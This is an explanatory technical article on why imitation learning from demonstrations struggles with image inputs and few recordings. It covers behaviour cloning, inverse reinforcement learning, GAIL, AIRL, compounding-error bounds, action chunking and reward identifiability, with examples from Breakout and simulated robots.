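# Why imitation learning from demonstrations struggles in high-dimensional environments, and the approaches proposed

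## Learning from demonstrations: the problem and the main methods

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The agent never sees the expert's reward, the number that measures how well the task is going. Imitation learning is useful when showing a behaviour is easier than writing a reward for it. Driving is a common example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that driving involves trading off following distance, speed, lane position and the safety of pedestrians, and that although they drive competently, they could not confidently assign weights to these factors. The main methods do well on many simulated robots, but much worse when there are few recordings and the agent sees the world through images.

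### Breakout as a decision problem

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The player scores points for each broken brick and loses one of five lives each time the ball gets past the paddle. At every time step, an agent observes a *state* s and picks an *action* a: move left, move right, stay, or launch the ball. The game then makes a *transition* to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The *reward* r is the change in score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used this definition to train a neural network to play Breakout and six other games from the screen and the score. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

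The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (Yu, Lyu and Tsang, 2020) uses γ = 0.99, which makes a brick broken 100 steps from now worth 0.37 of a brick broken now. The *horizon* H is the number of steps in an episode. The full expert game of Breakout in that paper lasted 2,301 steps. A reinforcement learning agent sees the rewards and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. An imitation learner instead has a *demonstration*, a sequence of the expert's states and usually actions. It can often play the game too, but without seeing the score.

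A state has to hold enough information to predict what comes next. A single frame of Breakout is not enough, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Mnih and colleagues therefore converted each 210 × 160 colour frame to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels and stacked the last four frames, giving a state of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values.

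### What "high-dimensional" means

Each of those values is one dimension of the state. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) compare the Atari state with that of Humanoid, a walking figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo and one of the simulator's harder tasks. Humanoid's state has 376 dimensions, and the Atari state has 75 times as many. Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo robot, has only 11.

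The task depends on far fewer quantities than the image has pixels. For Pong, Tucker and colleagues count the positions and velocities of the paddles and the ball, plus the score. For Breakout, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) lists 35 variables in the console's memory: one for the paddle, two for the ball, one for the score and similar displays, and 31 others, such as whether each block still exists. Keeping the ball in play requires about five numbers: the paddle's position and the ball's two coordinates and two velocity components.

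Learning from images is hard partly because the learner must find those five numbers. A missing row of bricks changes hundreds of pixels but may not change the correct move, whereas shifting the ball from slightly left of the paddle to slightly right changes only a few pixels and can reverse the correct move. A Humanoid learner has an easier start because its inputs are already physical quantities such as joint angles and velocities.

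### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as supervised learning. It adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs. For Breakout, a network would receive the four stacked frames and learn to put high probability on the expert's next action. The agent does not need to play during training. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained their cloned policies on 70% of the pairs and stopped when the error on the other 30% no longer fell.

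The method needs the expert's actions, which some recordings lack. A motion-capture clip, for instance, shows how a body moved but not which torques moved it. The objective also does not account for where an action leads. A slightly wrong move can take the learner to a state the demonstrations do not cover, where its next move is likely to be worse (compounding error).

### Inverse reinforcement learning

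Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise it. Because the reward ranks whole sequences of behaviour, training encourages the policy to recover from mistakes.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). In Breakout one feature might be "a brick has just broken". The expected return of a policy is then w·μ(π), where

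μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)]

is the policy's vector of *feature expectations*, the discounted amount of each feature it collects. The algorithm estimates this vector for the expert by averaging over the demonstrations, and starts from an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until the margin falls below a tolerance ε. Some mixture of the collected policies now has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Its return is within ε of the expert's too, for every weight vector whose absolute values sum to at most 1. That covers the true reward, which the algorithm may never identify.

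Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The bound depends on the number of features but not on the number of states, which is encouraging for Breakout if someone supplies the features. Using all 28,224 pixel values as features instead of the 35 memory variables makes the bound about 1,550 times larger at δ = 0.05. Even then, a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses could hardly express Breakout's score.

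Feature matching has an ambiguity that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and many different mixtures of policies produce the same feature counts. Their answer is to choose, among all distributions over paths that match the expert's counts, the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference the data do not require. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is

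P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where f_ζ is the path's total feature count, θ the reward weights, and Z(θ) the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To fit θ, the algorithm follows a simple gradient: the expert's average feature counts minus the counts the current model expects. If the expert breaks more bricks than the model does, the weight on breaking bricks goes up.

An example in the paper shows the advantage of the path-level formula. Three routes of equal reward lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turning. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses action by action gives the third route one half and the other two a quarter each, although the driver has no reason to prefer it. On data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with 22 features per path, the maximum-entropy model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance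 with the routes taken, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route.

The road network had over 300,000 states, and the algorithm could go through all of them because the connections between them were known. Nobody can list the possible screens of Breakout this way. The features were also given in advance, but for images somebody has to find them first.

### Adversarial imitation: GAIL

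Ho and Ermon asked what policy results from running a maximum-entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning with any reward function allowed, and then reinforcement learning on its output. They proved that the outcome is a policy whose *occupancy measure* lies close to the expert's. The occupancy measure says how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

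A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of its occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) times the reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function. An algorithm can therefore match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without searching for a reward function.

Exact matching would be a mistake with a finite recording. Almost every state-action pair in a large environment is missing from it, and an exact match would forbid the agent to visit any of them. In Breakout that rules out nearly every screen. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) therefore minimises a softer distance, which it estimates with a classifier, the *discriminator* D. Here D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round; Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues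 (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, use the labelling given here.) The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) = E_π[−log π(a | s)] is the policy's entropy and λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the objective favours varied actions. With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. That divergence is zero only when the measures coincide. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents GAIL in this form.

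Training repeats four steps:

1. Collect rollouts: the current policy plays, and the program stores the state-action pairs.
2. Update the discriminator, raising D on the expert's pairs and lowering it on the agent's.
3. Turn its output into a reward, r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)), for each of the agent's pairs.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on those rewards. Ho and Ermon used TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

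The reward is 2.30 for a pair with D = 0.9, 0.69 for one with D = 0.5, and 0.01 for one with D = 0.01. Every step gives a positive reward, so surviving longer raises the agent's total whatever the demonstrations contain, and survival happens to be most of the task in Breakout.

GAIL takes its two-player scheme from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that a GAN's generator learns from gradients that flow back through the discriminator, whereas GAIL's policy receives only a reward. The agent therefore has to find out by trial which actions increase that reward. GAIL also depends on the discriminator generalising, and the discriminator can overfit when it is trained on images from few recordings.

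### What AIRL adds

If GAIL succeeds completely, its discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and the reward is the same for every action. Nothing remains that could train a second agent. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that survives training, and gave the discriminator of their method, AIRL, a special form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

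f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The current policy supplies π(a | s), so the discriminator learns only f. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). When the agent and expert become indistinguishable, D is again 0.5, but f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities and still contains information.

Splitting f into g and h addresses another ambiguity. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from demonstrations whether the reward contains such a term. The term does harm when the environment changes, because it can make the reward depend on the old transitions. In AIRL, h can absorb this term. If g depends only on the state, it recovers the expert's reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic,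 and the environment's states are sufficiently linked.

Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant". They learned a reward from an intact ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy. The policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. A GAIL policy carried over from the intact ant scored −58.8. The two methods performed about equally when the body stayed the same, so AIRL's form helps when a reward is reused but does little for plain imitation.

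### Few demonstrations, many dimensions, hard exploration

Imitation learning from images often involves three difficulties at once: few demonstrations, many input dimensions, and states that the agent rarely reaches by trial and error. Comparing results across tasks helps to separate them. The Breakout row below comes from Yu and colleagues, and the other rows come from Ho and Ermon, whose demonstrations have about 50 steps each.

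| Task | Input dimensions | Recorded steps | Random | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | about 50 | −200.0 | −136.8 | −101.6 | −98.8 |
| Hopper | 11 | about 200 | 14.5 | 50.6 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 11 | about 1,250 | 14.5 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Humanoid | 376 | about 4,000 | 122.9 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Breakout | 28,224 | 1,577 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 346.4 |

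On Hopper, which has only 11 inputs, behaviour cloning can fail badly when demonstrations are scarce, but more of them largely fix the problem. GAIL copes there with 200 demonstrated steps, but it also uses 25 million steps of practice in the environment, and 75 million on Humanoid.

Mountain Car is an exploration problem with two inputs, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The random policy scored exactly −200, which means it never reached the top in time. GAIL came close to the expert with just one demonstration, so demonstrations can make exploration easier, although hard exploration can also hamper learning from them.

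Breakout has 75 times as many dimensions as Humanoid and less than half as many recorded steps, so its row does not show which difference makes GAIL fail. Peng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by training a simulated humanoid to run from a single clip. Given the clip as motion-capture data, GAIL reproduced the run with an average joint error of 0.17 radians, close to the 0.14 of a hand-designed reward. Given the clip as 64 × 64 colour video, it did not learn to run. Changing the form of the input was enough to make GAIL fail, although the change from joint angles to pixels alters what each number means as well as how many there are.

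### Matching the recording, matching the expert, exceeding the expert

In this literature, "success" can mean that an agent matches the score in the demonstration, matches the expert's score over a full game, or outperforms the expert. Yu and colleagues distinguish these three meanings. They train on *one-life demonstrations*, recordings that stop when the player first loses a life.

The gap between matching the recording and matching the expert varies by game. In Breakout, the recording scores 305.0 and the expert averages 346.4, so an agent that matches the recording comes close to the expert. In Kung Fu Master, the recording scores 6,500 and the expert averages 23,488, so an agent could double the recording's score and still be far below the expert.

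Exceeding the expert is a different goal from matching it, because a policy with the expert's occupancy measure earns exactly the expert's return. GAIL's score of 10,201 on Humanoid is not a real exception, since scores varied by more than 1,300 from run to run. Yu and colleagues argue that demonstrations contain no information on how to outperform them. Tucker and colleagues are more hopeful about inverse reinforcement learning. If a noisy expert usually picks the better action, a learner can infer the reward behind those choices and then pursue it without the noise. This works only if the inferred reward is also correct for play the expert never demonstrated.

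Yu and colleagues' own agent scored 426.9 on Breakout, well above the expert. Its reward was the prediction error of a model trained on the demonstration to predict the next screen. This reward does not measure how closely the agent imitates the expert, so the score alone cannot show how much the agent learned from the demonstration.

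## How small errors grow when demonstrations cover few states

In compounding error, one mistake leads a cloned policy into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes. How much this harms performance depends on the horizon, on whether actions are discrete or continuous, and on how easily the learner can recover.

### The classical bound

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each step pays a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states: the probability, averaged over the H steps, that it picks a different action from the expert. The *imitation gap* is the expert's expected return minus the learner's. A bound on it follows in three steps:

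1. Until its first error, the learner behaves exactly like the expert, so ε describes it correctly up to that point.
2. The expected number of errors on the expert's states is εH, so the probability of at least one error in an episode is at most εH.
3. After an error, ε no longer tells us anything about the learner, which can lose at most the whole return, H.

The gap is therefore at most εH × H = εH². With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this bound is 100, which is the whole attainable return, so it guarantees nothing for a learner that agrees with the expert 99% of the time. If the learner could recover after each error and lost only one step's reward, the gap would be about εH = 1.

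The worst case can happen in a 100-step task if a learner always makes a fatal error on the first step and never errs again. Its average error rate is only 1 in 100, but it loses all 100 steps. If it instead has a 1% chance of a fatal error at every step, it loses about 37 steps on average.

Most tasks allow partial recovery from a mistake. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) define μ as the largest loss in total reward that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Methods in which the expert corrects the learner during training can replace one factor of H, the number of steps in the task, with μ in the error bound.

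The number of input dimensions affects the bound only through the error rate ε. A network that has to find the ball and paddle among 28,224 pixel values needs more data to reach a given ε.

### Discrete actions: the horizon matters less

The classical bound takes ε as given. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, standard learning theory gives an ε of around log|Π|/n. Substituting this into εH² suggests that the number of demonstrations must grow with the square of the horizon H. Foster and colleagues show that this is too pessimistic, because the bound on ε and the εH² bound are not both tight in the same problem.

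Suppose two learners both have an average per-step error of ε = 0.01 over episodes of H = 100 steps. One makes a single error in every episode and could lose all the reward each time. The other errs on all 100 steps of one episode in a hundred and never in the rest, so it loses at most 1 on average. The gap between a learner's reward and the expert's depends on the probability that they disagree at least once during an episode, which the per-step average does not determine.

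Their remedy is to train with the logarithmic loss, which amounts to maximising the sum of log π(a | s), the usual behaviour cloning objective. Adding up the logarithms over an episode gives the log-probability of all the expert's choices in it, so minimising the loss fits the distribution of whole episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

imitation gap ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

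where R is the largest possible total reward. H does not appear. If an episode pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, the bound is the same for long and short tasks. If every step can pay up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly instead of quadratically.

This result requires several assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic, and one of the candidate policies matches it exactly.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic dependence returns.
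- The total reward stays within a fixed range R as the horizon changes, if the gap is to be fully independent of H.

With a randomised expert, the gap may shrink only as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations may again have to grow as H² when every step gives a reward. The choice of loss matters less if training is perfect. A deterministic learner trained by counting errors gets the same guarantee as one trained with the logarithmic loss, provided it reproduces every demonstrated action. If it misses a few, the remaining error can again be multiplied by H, whereas the logarithmic loss is robust to imperfect training.

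Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with 17 state dimensions, and on the Atari game Beamrider, played from colour images. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed at 1. The gap between imitator and expert barely changed with the horizon on Walker2d and fell slightly on Beamrider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more state-action pairs. The imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy exactly. In a bracket-matching task where longer sequences required a more complex policy, the gap grew with the horizon.

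Long episodes alone therefore do not explain why cloning fails on Atari, but scarce demonstrations might. Even with only two candidate policies, at δ = 0.05, it takes at least 36 demonstrations for the bound to fall below the whole attainable return. Yu and colleagues' Breakout agents had one demonstration. The bound also depends on dimension. For a policy that weights d features linearly and learns from n demonstrations, it is proportional to d/n, up to logarithmic factors, so using raw pixels increases the number of demonstrations needed, as it does in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

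### Continuous actions: errors can grow exponentially

A learner can match an expert's actions exactly in Breakout, where the player chooses among a few buttons, but almost never in robotics, where an action is a list of real numbers such as torques. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give an example in which a learner's average distance from the expert's action shrinks as 1/n, yet its probability of choosing a different action remains 1, so a guarantee based on exact agreement is useless.

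They also prove that small distances can grow exponentially even when the environment is *stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. In their main result, the transitions and the expert are also smooth and deterministic. For some problems of this kind, the learner's error during execution is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a cap that depends on the smoothness of the policy. At H = 100, 1.05^H is about 130.

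The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert, that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, and the demonstrations show how the expert responds along only one of them. A learner that copies this response must still choose a coefficient a for its response to errors in the other coordinate. In one version of the example, each step multiplies such an error by 1.5 + a in the first environment and by a − 0.875 in the second. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which gives multipliers of 1.1875 and −1.1875. The error then grows by about 19% per step in either environment, or 31-fold in 20 steps.

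Both environments are stable on their own, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not imitate the expert. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations of a related example, random actions led to smaller final errors than any of the learned policies. During training, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in execution rose, so a low validation error can be misleading.

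The lower bounds hold even for demonstrations far longer than H steps, because the extra steps never show how the expert corrects the missing coordinate. More demonstrations reduce the initial error, but only as a power of their number n, so n would have to grow exponentially with the horizon to cancel a factor of 1.05^H.

The 1.05^H result covers any method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, with random noise independent of that state. This includes behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning (which learns from a fixed dataset), and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction with the environment. It does not cover methods that are given the transitions, or GAIL, which trains in the environment while matching the expert's distribution. If the environment may be unstable without control, a second result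 gives a factor of 2^H for every method that learns only from demonstrations, including those whose policies depend on the past.

These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions that avoid them. If the expert's states are spread widely enough in every direction and the expert can recover from disturbances, the bound for ordinary behaviour cloning grows only polynomially with H. The states that the demonstrations cover therefore matter, as well as the number of demonstrations.

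### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

Robotics researchers commonly respond to compounding error in two ways. In action chunking, a policy predicts several actions from one observation and executes them before making another observation. Exploratory data collection changes the demonstrations so that they show the expert recovering from small disturbances.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses both methods. Chunking helps when the environment is stable without control. The policy cannot react badly to its own deviations while a chunk runs, and the environment's stability shrinks those deviations. Under further conditions on the learned policy, a long enough chunk keeps the total squared deviation within a constant factor of the squared error on the expert's states, regardless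 of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe stability and smoothness.

They tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated assembly task from the Robomimic benchmark, with a deterministic expert and full access to the physical state. Executing longer chunks of actions improved success much more than only predicting them. Chunking suits many robot arms because the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them, which keeps it stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that stability, chunking made performance much worse.

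For unstable environments, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the recording shows how the expert responds. Two details are important:

- The recording must store the action the expert intended, not the noisy one that the robot executed. In a HalfCheetah test with large noise, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, whereas training on the intended actions improved performance.
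- Some demonstrations should remain free of noise. Noise shifts the average path, so a learner trained only on noisy episodes may imitate poorly along the normal one.

If half the episodes are clean and half are noisy, and the transitions and policies are smooth, the bound on squared deviation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. The noise and the compounding errors both enter through the robot's actions, so the noise produces the most data in the directions where errors grow fastest and does not have to explore every dimension of the state. In the simulations, this approach performed about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. It requires control over how the demonstrations are recorded, so it cannot repair an existing set of clean recordings.

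### Is chunking effective because it shortens the horizon?

A common explanation for why action chunking helps is that the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to err. Over H steps, a policy that executes five actions at a time makes only H/5 decisions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* using *delayed policies*, which make as many decisions as an ordinary policy but base each action on an observation from several steps earlier.

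The main test was Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The policy received two 128 × 128 colour images and readings from the robot's joints and gripper. On Robomimic, it received physical states instead of images. The table gives percentage success rates with the best chunk length and the best delay for each task set.

| Tasks | Input | Single-step | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay |
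|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | images | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | images | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | states | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Transport | states | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | states | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, delayed policies matched chunked ones overall, so a shorter effective horizon cannot explain the improvement there. Lazzati and colleagues propose two other reasons. One is that human demonstrators pause, for example stopping at a drawer handle for several steps before pulling. The current image alone does not show how long the arm has been waiting, but an older image may show it still approaching. Across the Libero-90 tasks, observations from ten steps earlier predicted the expert's action better than current ones. But this advantage hardly correlated with how much chunking helped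 on each task, so pauses are only part of the explanation.

The other reason is that older observations contain less accumulated error. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, that a deviation of size d in the state or action changes the next state by at most d, and that the policies and the reward are no more sensitive than that. If an ordinary policy is off course by d, its action can be off by another d, so the deviation can double at every step and grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps. If the next k actions all depend on an observation from before the deviation grew, each adds at most d, so the deviation is at most (k + 1)d after k steps and grows by a factor of at most (k + 1)^(H/k) over H steps.

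At H = 20 and k = 5, the worst-case factor for ordinary policies is 2^20 = 1,048,576, and the upper bound for both chunked and delayed policies is 6^4 = 1,296. Both factors multiply ε and an unspecified constant, so they are not predicted losses. The comparison also assumes that the policy can predict every action in the chunk within the same error ε, which is harder if the future is uncertain. When the robot's next position is approximately the one the policy commands, error grows much more slowly, as H² for an ordinary policy and H²/k for the other two, or 400 and 80 here.

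Delay does not fully explain chunking's advantage. Delayed policies fell well behind chunked ones on Tool Hang, and generally did in three tasks on a real robot arm. Choosing the delay at random at each step closed most of the gap on Robomimic and all of it on the real robot. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunked policy behaves like an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose errors partly offset one another, because it learns to predict each action from observations of different ages. The random-delay policy also makes a decision at every step, so its results are further evidence against the shorter-horizon explanation. At 50–60 actions per second, however, delayed policies could not replace chunking, and executing short sequences together did improve performance.

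### How far large robot datasets help

Even with more data, chunking remains more common than single-step cloning. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large-scale robot policy since ACT, a 2023 system that helped introduce chunking in its current form, predicts and executes chunks. One of these policies, π0.5 (2025), is a large model that controls robots from images and written instructions. After further training on Libero, it performed equally well with delayed actions and with chunks, so the finding about delay is not limited to small networks.

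The continued use of chunking suggests that large datasets have not removed the problem. Measuring how much they reduce it would require training the same single-step and chunked policies on datasets of increasing size. The Libero-90 result provides this comparison at one dataset size. A single network trained on all 4,500 demonstrations succeeded 20 percentage points less often when it acted one step at a time than when it used chunks.

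The theory suggests that the variety of demonstrations matters more than their number. Thousands of similar, successful recordings reduce the error on familiar states but may never show a recovery from a mistake. A dataset that includes different starting positions, small mistakes and corrections covers more of the states a learner reaches after an error.

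## What a few demonstrations leave undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation use the same demonstrations as behaviour cloning, so they too lack information about states the expert never visited. They compensate with assumptions about the reward, practice in the environment, or both.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified a key difficulty they called degeneracy: the observed policy is optimal under many different reward functions. This can happen even in a grid of six squares.

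| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | | goal |
| Bottom row | | | hole |

The agent moves one square at a time, the episode ends at the goal or in the hole, and γ = 0.9. In the only demonstration, the expert moves right twice. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the hole gives an unknown reward x, and there are no other rewards. From the start, the goal is two moves away and worth 0.9, while the hole is three moves away and worth 0.81x. The demonstrated route is therefore optimal for every x below 1.11.

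If the agent instead starts in the bottom middle square, next to the hole, it can step into the hole for x, or go up and then right to the goal for 0.9. It heads for the goal if x = 0 but steps into the hole if x = 1. Both rewards fit the demonstration perfectly, and more recordings of the same route would not distinguish between them.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, the reward is effectively unconstrained in states that an optimal expert never visits, except that leaving the expert's path must not become the better choice. In the grid, that exception limits x to 1.11, though a larger x would also fit if moving down from the top row carried a big enough penalty.

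Observing the expert in every state would narrow the choice without settling it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an expert who maximises reward plus λ times entropy, and assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. For any choice of numbers v(s), one per state, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

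makes the expert's policy optimal. With 1,000 states and four actions, a reward function has 4,000 entries. The action probabilities supply 3,000 independent values, which leaves 1,000 free. Watching the expert pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, would determine the reward up to a constant.

Skalse and colleagues point out that much of this ambiguity is harmless if the goal is an optimal policy for the same environment. It matters more when the transitions change. If the reward may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the expert perfectly can take any expected value wherever the new transitions differ from the old ones. Rewards that depend only on the current state, like the one AIRL can learn, are not ambiguous in this way.

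Ambiguity also matters when training stops short of an optimal policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in every problem larger than one state with two actions, some rewards share all their optimal policies but rank other policies differently. In the grid, x = 0.5 and x = −1 give the same optimal moves from every square, but falling into the hole is better than bumping into a wall forever when x = 0.5 and worse when x = −1. A learner that is still far from optimal, as most are on image-based games, relies on these rankings to improve.

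### Why matching visits can work with one demonstration

An algorithm that matches the expert's occupancy measure does not need to work out the hole's reward. All the expert's recorded visits are in the top row, so an agent in the bottom middle square can match them more closely by moving up. Learning this requires information about where the agent's actions lead, either given in advance or gathered through practice. Behaviour cloning does not use that information.

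Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, prove how much it can help in a class of problems modelled on simulated walking robots:

- The states divide into good and bad ones, and bad states pay nothing.
- In a good state, the expert's action pays 1 and can lead to any good state.
- Any other action pays 0 and leads to a bad state, as when a robot falls over.
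- No action leads out of a bad state.

Their method compares the agent's visit frequencies with those in the demonstrations at each time step and minimises the sum of the absolute differences. With |S| states and N demonstrations, its imitation gap is at most of order min{1, √(|S|/N)}, regardless of the horizon H. Behaviour cloning's worst-case imitation gap on these problems is of order min{H, |S|H²/N}.

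In an example with 20 states and a horizon of 1,000, the expert earns 1,000. With one demonstration, √(|S|/N) is about 4.5, so the bound for matching is capped at 1, or 0.1% of the expert's return, up to a constant factor. The bound for cloning is 1,000, the expert's entire return. With 2,000 demonstrations, the bound for matching drops to 0.1, but |S|H²/N is still 10,000, which exceeds the expert's return, so cloning has no useful guarantee.

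A two-step example shows where the advantage comes from. An episode starts in good state 1 or good state 2 with equal probability, and the expert's action then leads to either one with equal probability. Both recordings happen to start in state 1, and one then moves to state 2, so neither shows what to do in state 2 at the first step.

A cloned policy has to guess in state 2. It starts there half the time and picks the wrong action half of those times, so it loses both steps' reward with probability 0.25, an imitation gap of 0.5. For the matching method, let β be the probability that the learner takes the expert's action in state 2 at the first step. The first-step mismatch is 1 whatever β is. At the second step, the learner is in the bad state with probability 0.5(1 − β) and in each good state with probability 0.25(1 + β). In the recordings, these frequencies are 0 and 0.5, so the mismatch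 is 1 − β. The total, 2 − β, is smallest at β = 1. The learner therefore picks the expert's action in state 2 despite having no recording of that state, because any other action would lead to the bad state, which the expert never visits.

The same reasoning applies to every step except the last, which has no later visits to guide it, so the gap can stay near 1 however long the episode is. Xu and colleagues tested this prediction with one demonstration on Hopper and on an artificial problem with 20 states. The table gives the imitation gap, where negative values mean the learner slightly outscored the expert.

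| Problem | Method | H = 100 | H = 500 | H = 1,000 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Cloning | 2.6 | 571.4 | 2,543.0 | 6,241.4 |
| Hopper | Matching | 15.9 | −5.5 | 33.2 | −31.8 |
| 20 states | Cloning | 98.9 | 498.9 | 998.9 | 1,998.9 |
| 20 states | Matching | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The 20-state result probably exaggerates the weakness of cloning, because the cloned policy learns a separate rule for every time step. Foster and colleagues found that the strong dependence on the horizon returns in that case. A policy with one rule for all time steps could learn about many of the 19 good states from a single 1,000-step recording.

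The advantage of matching also disappears without the bad states. Xu and colleagues construct problems in which the agent stays in its starting state whatever it does, and only the expert's action is rewarded. A wrong action then has no later consequences that could reveal it, and the worst-case gap grows to order min{H, H√(|S|/N)}. Matching can even lead to errors in states that the recordings cover. Suppose two starting states are equally likely, but only four of ten recordings start in the first. The agent is in that state 50% of the time, but the expert's action in that state makes up only 40% of the recorded data. The agent can therefore take a wrong action there 10% of the time without increasing the mismatch.

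### Does an image-based game have this structure?

Xu and colleagues name Pong and Breakout as games that resemble their problems, because a wrong move can end the game. Breakout resembles them only partly, since many moves are harmless while the ball is travelling upwards and the player has five lives. These differences may not be serious, because an episode can end at the first lost life, and the analysis extends to cases with several good actions if the reward depends only on the state.

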